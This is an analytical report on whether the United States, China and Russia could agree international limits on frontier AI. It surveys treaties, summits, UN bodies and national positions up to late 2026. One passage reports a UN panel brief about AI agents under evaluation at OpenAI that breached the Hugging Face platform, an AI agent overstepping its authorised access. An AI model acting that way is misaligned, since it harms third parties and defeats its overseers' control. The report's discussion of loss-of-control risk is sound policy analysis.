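# Prospects for an international AI agreement under the second Trump administration, and the positions of China and Russia

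## What an international AI agreement would be, and what exists so far

An international AI agreement is an understanding between states about how they will develop or use artificial intelligence. It can be anything from a page of shared principles to a treaty with inspectors. Since Donald Trump began his second term as US president in January 2025, the hard question has been whether the United States, China and Russia could accept an agreement that limits how they develop or use AI. The most contested possible limit is on frontier AI, which means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of developing them.

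No AI agreement in force constrains frontier AI. By late October 2026 governments had signed several declarations, opened one convention for signature and set up two UN bodies for scientific advice and discussion. An agreement that constrained frontier AI would need a rule precise enough for a state to break, such as a cap on compute (the computing power used to train or run a model). The other parties would need a way to detect a breach, and the state responsible would have to face some consequence. The states with the largest AI programmes would also have to join. No existing instrument contains a rule this precise, so there has been nothing yet to check or enforce.

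### From declaration to enforceable limit

Agreements between states run from weak to strong, and five rungs are worth keeping apart.

1. In a shared declaration, governments state a common view or intention. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries adopted one under Finnish and Norwegian leadership, holding that AI "must remain under human direction, insight and control", according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. A text like this is a political commitment: a public promise that creates no legal duty.
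2. A confidence-building measure lowers the risk of misunderstanding without limiting capabilities. The line on which the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to warn each other of serious AI incidents is one.
3. Under a common standard, states test, measure or report in the same way. An early step towards one is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, which Scott and Pan (2026), in *Allies and partners*, recommend as a starting point for sharing test results.
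4. A binding limit is a rule that a state is legally obliged to follow and that forbids or caps something it could otherwise do. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons, but its parties have never agreed on a system of inspection.
5. The top rung adds verification (the ways in which parties check that the others keep the agreement) and enforcement (the costs imposed on a party that breaks it). Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, members without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which can report a violator to the UN Security Council.

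An agreement's legal form doesn't determine its strength. A legally binding treaty can leave its parties free to do nearly everything they did before, while a political promise can be quite specific. Assessing an AI agreement therefore means asking both whether it is legally binding and whether it limits what its parties can do.

### How the United States can commit itself

International law treats most written, binding agreements between states as treaties. US law uses the word more narrowly, and the president has three routes.

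A treaty in the US sense needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 take part. Neither party has held that many seats since the 1960s, so a treaty on AI would need substantial support from both parties.

An executive agreement binds the United States under international law as a treaty does, but doesn't require a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The president can conclude one on his own constitutional authority or with the approval of ordinary majorities in both houses of Congress. Richard Nixon took the congressional route in 1972 for the interim agreement with the Soviet Union that froze numbers of missile launchers. However, the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 bars the executive from obliging the country to limit its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner" without a treaty or legislation. It is an open question whether a cap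 on training frontier models would count as such a limit, since the same model can be used to write software for a bank and to plan a cyberattack.

A political commitment needs no vote. The Obama administration used one for the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, and Trump left the deal in 2018. This is the easiest route for an administration that wants to act quickly or doubts it has the votes, but it gives the other side the least assurance.

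### The Council of Europe convention

The nearest thing to an AI treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened it for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States signed that day under President Biden. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists twenty states and the EU as signatories as of late October 2026, but not China or Russia.

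Only the EU has ratified the convention, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced on 15 May 2026. To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). It therefore needs at least four more, and because the EU is not a member, at least three of those must come from members.

Even if it were in force, the convention would have almost no effect on frontier development. Article 3 excludes national defence (Council of Europe, 2024). Parties also need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that these activities respect international law. The article also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. On a plain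 reading, this last exemption would usually cover a company training a new frontier model in its own data centre.

Article 16 comes closest to a limit on the use of AI. Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it need not impose one. Parties report to a Conference of the Parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can make recommendations and help settle disputes amicably, but it has no inspectors and no power to punish.

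The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026). Governments gain some reputation by signing a formally binding text, though the institutions behind it have yet to start work. Signing does oblige a state not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose before it ratifies. But the text exempts so much that neither this duty nor the convention itself would limit the United States much.

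### The AI summits

Heads of government and ministers have also met at a series of AI summits, which attract more political attention than the convention but have less legal weight. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 states and the EU signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The signatories included the United States and China but not Russia. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the most concrete commitments came from sixteen AI companies, which promised to publish their plans for managing severe risks. The United States declined to sign the statement of the Paris summit in February 2025.

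The first summit, at Bletchley, was called the AI Safety Summit, but the emphasis had moved a long way by February 2026, when governments met in New Delhi for the AI Impact Summit. There Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, presented the American AI Export Program, which Scott and Pan describe as a package of financing and partnerships for selling US AI technology abroad. None of the four summits created a legal duty for any state or set any caps.

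The series did produce a regular scientific review. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the second edition, drew on guidance from about 100 experts and had the backing of 30 countries and international organisations, including China, Britain and the EU. Backing the report involves no commitments. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support the second, as the chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, confirmed.

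### The UN Panel and the UN Dialogue

The United Nations has the widest membership of any forum on AI. On 26 August 2025 its General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN Panel) and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the UN Dialogue). The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets out their mandate. The UN Panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter briefs. The UN Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, and its co-chairs write a summary.

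Neither body can impose limits, and the resolution confines both to non-military AI. Governments discuss autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, in a separate forum. The most ambitious task in the resolution is for the co-chairs of the second UN Dialogue, in 2027, to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, though such understandings would still be far from rules.

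Even this modest arrangement has divided the three powers. The Assembly adopted the founding resolution by consensus, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (Spain's Foreign Ministry, 2025). The United States could have forced a vote. At the same meeting, it did so on an unrelated text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and cast the only vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

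Six months later the US position had hardened. When the Assembly met on 12 February 2026 to appoint the 40 experts, the US representative asked for a recorded vote and called the two bodies a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* gives the official count as 117 in favour and 2 against (the United States and Paraguay), with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. China and Russia voted in favour, as The Pioneer's *UN panel on impact of artificial intelligence* reported, and so did US allies in Europe and Asia. Ukraine supported the UN Panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated, citing his links to a state-owned bank. Two American scientists still sit on the UN Panel, along with two members from China and one from Russia.

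The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. The *Preliminary Report* (2026) found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous AI systems are lacking, and that companies largely design the safety tests used to evaluate them. It also described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. The report contains no policy recommendations. According to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the co-chairs, Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, left them out because they thought giving advice would politicise the evidence. The panel's first thematic brief followed on 21 September 2026 and covered a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI (Independent International Scientific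 Panel on AI, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, 2026).

Governments took up the report at the first session of the UN Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United States attended despite its vote in February, but only at working level, with a senior adviser from the White House science office speaking about adoption, economic growth and liberty. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions made beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for poorer countries to build and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. If the governments' ranking is sincere, most states at the UN want access to AI more urgently than limits on it. Several policy specialists who discussed the session later that month were mildly positive about it, though others found the talks abstract. They doubted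 that the General Assembly would achieve much without US–China cooperation on specific issues.

The United States and China have meanwhile each gathered partners. The United States leads Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, whose non-binding declaration had 24 signatories after a summit in June 2026. China promotes the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, which aims to spread AI more widely. Neither aim requires a cap on frontier development.

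### Why these three states

The United States and China matter most because they build most of the technology. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and the rest of the world 13, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives lower figures for the same year, with 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. Part of the gap may be because the research group Epoch AI keeps adding models to the database behind Stanford's count. "Notable" is a broader category than "frontier", and US and Chinese companies develop an even larger share of the leading general-purpose models, almost all of them.

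Compute is even more lopsided. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China 15% and everyone else together 10%. These shares come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which counts only clusters that researchers could find. Its data end in early 2025 and are already dated, since the same study found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months. Newer estimates of chip production do not suggest that China is about to close the gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as the US firm Nvidia.

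Russia accounts for very little in these figures. Its models and clusters are among the 13 models and 10% of compute outside the United States and China. If the only aim were to slow the training of frontier models, a deal between the United States and China would currently cover nearly all of that training, and Russia's signature would add little.

Russia's influence is diplomatic and military. Like the United States and China, it is a permanent member of the UN Security Council and can veto any binding Council measure, including sanctions on a state that broke an AI agreement. Russia and the United States together hold nearly nine tenths of the world's nuclear warheads, and China has the third-largest arsenal. All three would be hard to force into an agreement, and each would hesitate to accept limits on military AI that the other two had not accepted.

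## The US administration's case against global AI rules

The United States opposes international rules on AI more openly than China or Russia does. It was the only one of the three to vote against the UN Panel, and in November 2026 President Trump told Pacific leaders that his government would not allow "globalist regulation" of AI. The administration took most of 2025 to arrive at this position. Officials have since repeated it at meeting after meeting, but they have also signed or proposed several things that don't fit it well.

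### From an executive order to a speech in Shenzhen

The administration first changed policy at home. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023. Biden's order had required companies to report to the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It directed officials to undo any actions under Biden's order that stood in the way, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The order doesn't mention treaties, but it mattered for an international agreement because a government that doesn't collect reports on large training runs at home has less information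 about them to offer other states.

Vice President J.D. Vance told delegates at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He promised that US technology would remain the world's standard, that the administration would avoid excessive regulation, that American AI would stay free of ideological bias and that workers would benefit. He wanted "international regulatory regimes" that help companies create AI instead of strangling it, so he didn't reject international rules as such, and most of his complaints were about European law. However, Stancy (2025) reported in *'Deregulatory flavor'* that Vance also warned against coordinating with "hostile foreign adversaries" on AI.

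The United States then refused to sign the summit's statement. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* reported that 61 signatories, including China, pledged to make AI inclusive, ethical and safe and to coordinate more closely on governing it. Britain also refused to sign, saying the text was vague about global governance and ignored national security. The statement was not legally binding, so the administration was at this point rejecting even a political commitment.

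The third pillar of the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 deals with diplomacy and security. Scott and Pan summarise it as covering exports of US technology, Chinese influence in international bodies, export controls and coordination on national security risks. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, the administration supported joint work among "likeminded nations" but complained that too many international efforts had promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct. It also objected to who took part, saying that Chinese companies had influenced other efforts in order to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

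Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that the United States rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" over AI (transcript in the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025)). He described social equity, climate catastrophism and "so-called existential risk" as ideological fixations, and put his trust instead in citizens, sovereign nations and the "cooperation of statesmen". The Stimson Center noted the change of tone. Eighteen months earlier, under Biden, the United States had drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. In October 2025 US diplomats repeated the new position in the Assembly's disarmament committee, calling efforts to control AI through global bodies "counterproductive" (the United States' *Thematic Statement on Other Disarmament Measures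 and International Security* (2025)).

In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said in New Delhi that AI governance had to be local, and that the UN Dialogue and similar forums kept up an atmosphere of fear. Jacob Helberg, under secretary of state for economic affairs, took a more qualified position at an Atlantic Council event in June 2026. He said the White House was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", but that officials were also discussing whether to coordinate with other countries against "real-world harms", such as cyberattacks, threats to physical infrastructure and deepfakes. Nextgov reported him as saying that the administration had not yet decided how far to go.

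Trump himself was blunter when he addressed the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation group in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting*. SI, or super intelligence, has been the administration's name for AI since September. He also called the technology "almost completely good", with some bad elements that needed careful management. Anews reported that he said he would meet Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin later that day.

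### The case at its strongest

The simplest argument is that the country in the lead loses most from a limit. The United States has far more compute than China. Suppose the largest US training run uses 100 units of compute and the largest Chinese run uses 25, and both double every year. Without a cap, the United States keeps its four-to-one lead. A cap of 100 would immediately stop US runs from growing, and China would catch up in two years. The cap would also strand a lot of investment. Kratsios put the infrastructure spending planned by the four largest US AI companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026.

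This objection applies to a cap on the level of compute, but governments could instead fix a ratio between countries. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. A similar AI treaty would preserve the US lead, but it would give China much less reason to sign. Japan came to resent its share, gave notice in 1934 that it would withdraw, and was no longer bound by the treaty by the end of 1936.

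The administration also worries that rivals would write the rules. The United States has one vote in the General Assembly, and even close allies voted against it on the UN Panel. Foreign rules also matter more to US companies than to most because, by Kratsios's count, a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. These seem fair reasons to be wary of letting a UN body make rules by majority vote. They are much weaker reasons to refuse a treaty, which no state has to join, and weaker still to refuse a deal between two governments, where each can veto any term.

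Officials also argue that global rules would increase bureaucracy. In New Delhi, Kratsios claimed that focusing on speculative risks entrenches established companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. He compared AI with nuclear power, which he said could have brought abundance if governments had not abandoned it. He had argued earlier, at the Security Council, that centralised control makes it easier to use AI for tyranny. In Paris, Vance gave the example of EU data protection law, saying that the cost of compliance is a serious burden for small firms.

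The point about established companies holds for rules that apply to every developer, but not for a cap on frontier training, which would bind only the handful of companies rich enough to reach it. The nuclear comparison can also support regulation, since accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did much to turn the public against nuclear power. Kratsios himself named lack of trust as one of two main obstacles to AI adoption in the United States, and described policies that safeguard the public interest as necessary to earn that trust. He wants those policies to be national, but an accident with a foreign model could damage trust in American models too.

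Much of the case rests on a judgement about risk. If frontier AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, a limit has large drawbacks and few benefits, and the administration is right to refuse one. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* links the US stance to scepticism about catastrophic risk. But the administration conceded in its Action Plan (AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) that the "inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood", and that unpredictable systems are hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan prescribes research into how models work and how to control them, along with intelligence gathering on foreign frontier projects. That is a sensible answer if the research keeps up with the models, but the plan has no provision for slowing down if it doesn't.

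### Would China sign and cheat?

The fullest argument that China would exploit an agreement comes from outside the government. Dodge and Hochberg (2026) wrote *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* for the National Institute for Public Policy, a defence think tank in Virginia. They are more hawkish than the administration and criticise its Action Plan for lacking geopolitical perspective. They think China strongly favours AI arms control.

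1. China intends to cheat. US companies would obey a treaty because American law would stand behind it, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies did not.
2. China is behind, above all in foundation models (large general-purpose models) and in the hardware that runs them. It gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to speed up.

The first reason concerns China's intentions, which Dodge and Hochberg infer from its conduct under trade agreements and from the older cases of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union under nuclear arms control. The Biological Weapons Convention would support their case better, because the Soviet Union helped to sponsor it and then ran a large secret weapons programme in violation of it. But that convention had no inspectors. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the two sides inspected each other's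 sites and destroyed 2,692 missiles. The United States later accused Russia of violating that treaty, but the alleged violations came after the inspections had ended. These cases suggest that a determined government will cheat when it expects to get away with it, which is a good argument against an unverified treaty but a weaker one against a verified treaty.

Their legal contrast is also too simple. The US Supreme Court held in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) that some treaties have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to implement them, and a political commitment places no legal duty on companies. A stronger argument would be that the US is more open. Journalists, whistleblowers and courts would probably expose a secret American training programme eventually, and China has far fewer such checks.

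China has asked for few limits, which is a further problem for the claim that it wants limits in order to break them. According to the United Nations transcript, its vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, spoke shortly before Kratsios at the Security Council and called for more help to developing countries, an end to technological barriers, and measures to prevent weapons that kill without human intervention. He didn't propose a cap on frontier training. Dodge and Hochberg themselves expect WAICO, the organisation that China promotes, to speed the spread of technology to China and its allies. That is evidence that Beijing wants access and influence, both of which it would get without agreeing to limits and then breaking them.

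The second reason depends on China being behind, which is true at least in hardware, where Huawei trails Nvidia by a wide margin. But countries that are behind don't always want limits. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it would have had to stop its own programme while the Americans kept their bombs until the controls were working. Whether China would gain from an AI limit depends on what the limit freezes, as with the cap and the ratio above.

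The two reasons also weaken each other a little, because the chip shortage that supposedly makes China want a treaty would make it harder for China to cheat on one. A secret training run above the cap would need a great many advanced chips. China could partly offset the shortage by using more efficient methods, or by training its models on the outputs of American ones, as Dodge and Hochberg think the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly did.

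Dodge and Hochberg also argue that no one could verify compliance with an AI treaty. They say the same model can draft a legal brief, a phishing campaign and a protein design without any change that an inspector could see. They also claim that no one can inspect or cap computing time, model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) or engineering talent. They disclose that Claude 4.7, a model made by the US company Anthropic, largely wrote the part of the paper that contains this argument, from ideas that came up in one author's conversation with it. That is a reason to examine the argument step by step, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

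The legal-brief example shows that an inspector can't tell what a model is used for by examining it, but it leaves open whether an inspector could count chips. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy depends on tracking chips, because they want the United States to deny China hardware, cloud access, software and talent. They admit that current controls have gaps. Singapore charged three men in February 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking to use such chips through the cloud. If those gaps can be closed well enough for denial to work, counting chips for a treaty can't be hopeless.

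In Dodge and Hochberg's favour, a treaty needs better detection than export controls do. An export ban still slows a rival that partly evades it, whereas a treaty that one side evades could leave the other worse off than no treaty would. Their argument therefore supports demanding a high standard of verification, but not their conclusion that the chance of a treaty limiting the autocracies is "essentially zero".

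Dodge and Hochberg also cite estimates that the West's control over the key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years, and they take this as a reason to go as fast as possible. It could equally be a reason to bargain soon, while the United States still has the most to offer and to withhold. Which conclusion is right depends on whether a few more years of lead would bring lasting security, which they mostly assume.

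### Coalitions in place of a treaty

The administration does want other countries to follow common standards, and it expects to spread them through the market. The government's web page for the *AI Action Plan* states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the global standards". Trump signed an order to promote AI exports on the day the plan came out. Under the export programme, industry groups propose complete packages of chips, models, software, applications and standards, and the Commerce Department selects some and helps to sell them abroad. Davis Polk (2025), a US law firm, described one purpose of the programme as displacing rival nations' products.

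Two weeks later Kratsios (2025), in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific ministers in South Korea. By the time he spoke in New Delhi, the offer had grown. Several US agencies and a new World Bank fund would help poorer countries pay for American systems, and a branch of the Peace Corps would send volunteers to help run them. A "national champions" scheme would fit partners' own AI companies into the American supply chain. Kratsios told his audience that the United States wasn't trying to impose global standards or lock customers in, but that seems to conflict with the government's own web page.

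Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain initiative, covers production. At the New Delhi summit, India signed its declaration and a bilateral partnership that promises an approach "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship", according to Boston Global Forum's *Michael Kratsios at India AI Impact Summit 2026*. On 15 November 2026 a smaller group adopted the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, which sets out a framework for protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure and for strengthening trusted supply chains. Its ten signatories, none of them EU members, are the United States, Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, according to Asianet Newsable.

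A coalition of this kind suits the administration because Washington chooses the members and no outside body supervises it. It can decide who gets American chips and on what terms, but it can't restrain China, which isn't a member. Such coalitions help prevent an accident or an arms race in frontier AI only so far as they keep China behind.

Scott and Pan found some allies worried that relying fully on American systems would give Washington a "kill switch" to use in a diplomatic dispute. Several governments, in Europe and elsewhere, are considering ways to favour local suppliers or keep data at home, though Scott and Pan judged that in early 2026 the threat to US companies was still "more a risk than a reality". American sales become a weaker substitute for agreed rules as more partners hedge in this way.

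The second part of the administration's approach is to leave international bodies. Trump ordered US withdrawal from the World Health Organization on his first day and later from UNESCO, whose members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. Nextgov reports that he has also cut funding for others. Leaving conflicts with the Action Plan's aim of countering Chinese influence in such bodies, since a country that has left can't object to a draft or vote against it. The administration has been less consistent on AI itself, since it still took part in the first UN Dialogue.

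### What does not fit, and what it leaves open

In New Delhi, Kratsios advised governments against international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". Taken literally, this rules out every agreement, since any that is not purely symbolic imposes obligations and so gives up some self-determination. Yet the United States was among the more than 90 countries and organisations that endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the same summit, as were China, the EU and every other member of the G7. Brookings found the US signature noteworthy because the United States had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. In practice, then, the administration will sign a political commitment when it finds the text acceptable.

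Trump himself had made a more ambitious proposal the day before Kratsios rejected centralised control at the Security Council. On 23 September 2025, he told the General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing an AI verification system that everyone could trust. He said he hoped the UN would play a constructive role. The offer was surprising because the United States had rejected a draft inspection protocol for the convention in 2001.

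It is unclear how far officials have taken the idea. Trump gave no design or timetable in the speech. A month later US diplomats told the disarmament committee that AI would "increase confidence in arms control agreements", but their statement contains nothing specific on biological weapons, which the committee debates separately. Even so, the proposal shows the president endorsing a binding ban, international verification and a role for the UN in one plan. The plan would use AI to monitor compliance without restricting AI itself, so it wouldn't slow down American companies.

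The same distinction helps explain the incident channel with China, since a warning line creates no authority above the two governments and sets no limits. Similar arrangements against cyberattacks or deepfakes would fit Helberg's category of "real-world harms", and the coalitions could agree on common tests or security standards. The administration could accept the first three rungs of the ladder from declaration to enforced treaty, provided that it can pick its partners and that no international body is in charge.

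It is harder to tell whether the administration would accept binding limits, because Kratsios and Trump object to different things. Kratsios objects to governing AI through an international institution, citing centralised control, bureaucracy and loss of sovereignty. A short treaty between two or three governments that banned one dangerous use of AI, with no new organisation to run it, would avoid most of his objections. Trump, speaking in Shenzhen, objected to "anything to control or stifle" the technology, which would include limits that need no institution. A cap on frontier training would fall under that description however its drafters worded it. He might accept a ban on a single military use if he saw it as managing one of the "bad elements" he mentioned in the same speech. The administration's position rests on speeches and executive orders, so Trump could legally reverse it without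 asking Congress.

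## China's case for UN-centred governance without a slowdown

At their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi Jinping told Trump that their two countries should coordinate to guard against the dangers of AI and make sure it always remains under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The same day, Trump told Pacific leaders that he opposed any global regulation of AI. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders' approaches as contrasting. They do differ on institutions, since China wants the United Nations at the centre of AI governance and has also founded its own organisation. They differ less on limits, because none of Beijing's main proposals includes a cap on frontier development.

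### What Beijing proposes

Xi's formula in Shenzhen dates back three years to the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's basic text on the subject. He announced it in October 2023, the day after the United States tightened its chip controls. It states that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back, and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt supply chains. Under the Initiative, developers should build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, and keep them under human control. It also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

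Premier Li Qiang presented a longer Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own plan. Most of its 13 points concern development and use, including data centres, open-source software and help for poorer countries. The plan also supported creating the UN Panel and the UN Dialogue. Under the point on safety, governments would assess risks, build testing systems and share information about threats. Sharing information and agreeing on tests are the second and third rungs of the ladder from declaration to enforced treaty. Neither text contains rules precise enough to judge whether a state has complied.

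Beijing has not defined "human control" much more precisely since. The phrase could mean that a person approves each important action, or only that someone can switch the system off. A government could endorse it and still train any model it liked. Xi used the phrase at the White House in September 2026, according to the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). In November he and Trump apparently applied it to military decisions, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement includes this understanding.

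Xi presented AI to wider audiences that month mainly as a source of growth. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (Xi, 2026), he offered business leaders deeper cooperation on AI to drive growth. The next day, in *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping* (Xi, 2026), he urged the region's governments to "encourage the broad application of AI" and build an open ecosystem for innovation.

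### The organisation in Shanghai

Li had also proposed WAICO in July 2025, and Xi promoted it at that year's Asia-Pacific summit, as Tanner and colleagues recount. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The 29 founding members included Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to the state news agency Xinhua's report *成立世界人工智能合作组织协定签署仪式在上海举行* (冯 and 唐, 2026). The Cuban radio station CMHW also lists Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, Belarus and Serbia, and counts ten African and twelve Asian states, in *Cuba y otros 28 países fundan en China una organización global*. Eight more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 30 and 31 July, according to 千龙网's *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》* (2026). That makes at least 37 signatories, and none of the countries named is a G7 member.

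The official release, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body that will keep AI developing in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". A state television report republished in 海口网's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026) lists its planned work, starting with training, joint research and technical cooperation for developing countries. WAICO will also match countries that need AI with countries that can supply it, encourage shared open-source projects, and support the UN's role in governance, but the report doesn't list safety testing among its tasks.

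The WAICO agreement covers functions, structure, decision-making and membership, so members presumably take on the ordinary duties of membership. But according to the same television report, joining will not place "unnecessary" constraints on a country's AI development or stop it from working with others. The word "unnecessary" leaves room for some constraint, though the official descriptions don't identify one. Like the Council of Europe convention, WAICO seems to rest on a formal agreement between states that leaves frontier developers as free as before. In July it was not yet running.

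Chinese officials present WAICO as supporting the UN, and Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. Tanner and colleagues instead see an ambition to build "an alternative institutional structure". Both can be true, since China can argue for the UN in New York and work with willing governments in Shanghai when UN talks stall. Like the US-led Pax Silica, WAICO lets its sponsor lead a group that its main rival hasn't joined.

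### What Beijing turns down

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed. Asked about this two days later, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

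The Russian technology site iXBT, in *Правительство Китая отвергло призывы миллиардеров из технологической отрасли к замедлению развития ИИ* (2026), took this to mean that Beijing saw no reason for a pause. That is a fair inference, but Guo didn't say so. According to a Chinese account, *外交部：散播人工智能威胁叙事不符合任何一方利益* (曹 and 吴, 2026), he objected to spreading "threat narratives" of all kinds. Amodei's essay contained warnings about both AI and China, and Guo could have meant either or both.

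When a journalist raised the slowdown again the next day, Guo said the speed of AI's development made it more important to "promptly strengthen safeguards to prevent it from getting out of control", and that no single country or company could find the solution alone (Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026)). Beijing would therefore address the risk by adding safeguards while development continues. It has rejected a slowdown proposed by American executives, but because Trump also opposes one, it has not had to say how it would respond if Washington offered one.

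It is unclear whether China would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. Its emphasis on sovereignty suggests that it would resist, and it has refused to join nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia. But China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and accepts international inspections under it, so it does not oppose inspection in principle. However, a government would probably have more to hide at a leading AI laboratory than at a declared chemical plant.

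China complains about US chip controls but evidently doesn't refuse every deal that leaves them in place. In September it agreed to the incident channel and to regular talks without first getting the controls lifted, as Mint reported. On 16 November 2026 the United States moved to stop Chinese companies from reaching advanced chips through overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *APEC focuses on safe, responsible AI use, China's ex-UN envoy says* (2026). China promised to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi calls for free and open trade at APEC summit*, but three days later Xi proposed cooperation on AI safety to Trump.

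A deal that limited China's own development would be a harder test. In May a research centre at Fudan University called chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in AI talks (Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026)). It thought China was unlikely to accept "conditional approval" of chip sales in place of fair market access. It had in mind Nvidia's H200 chips, which Washington had reportedly allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy, up to 75,000 each. In return, the US government would take a share of the revenue, and the chips would have to pass through the United States for testing, which made Beijing worry about tampering and back doors. When the centre published its analysis, Nvidia had not delivered any of the chips.

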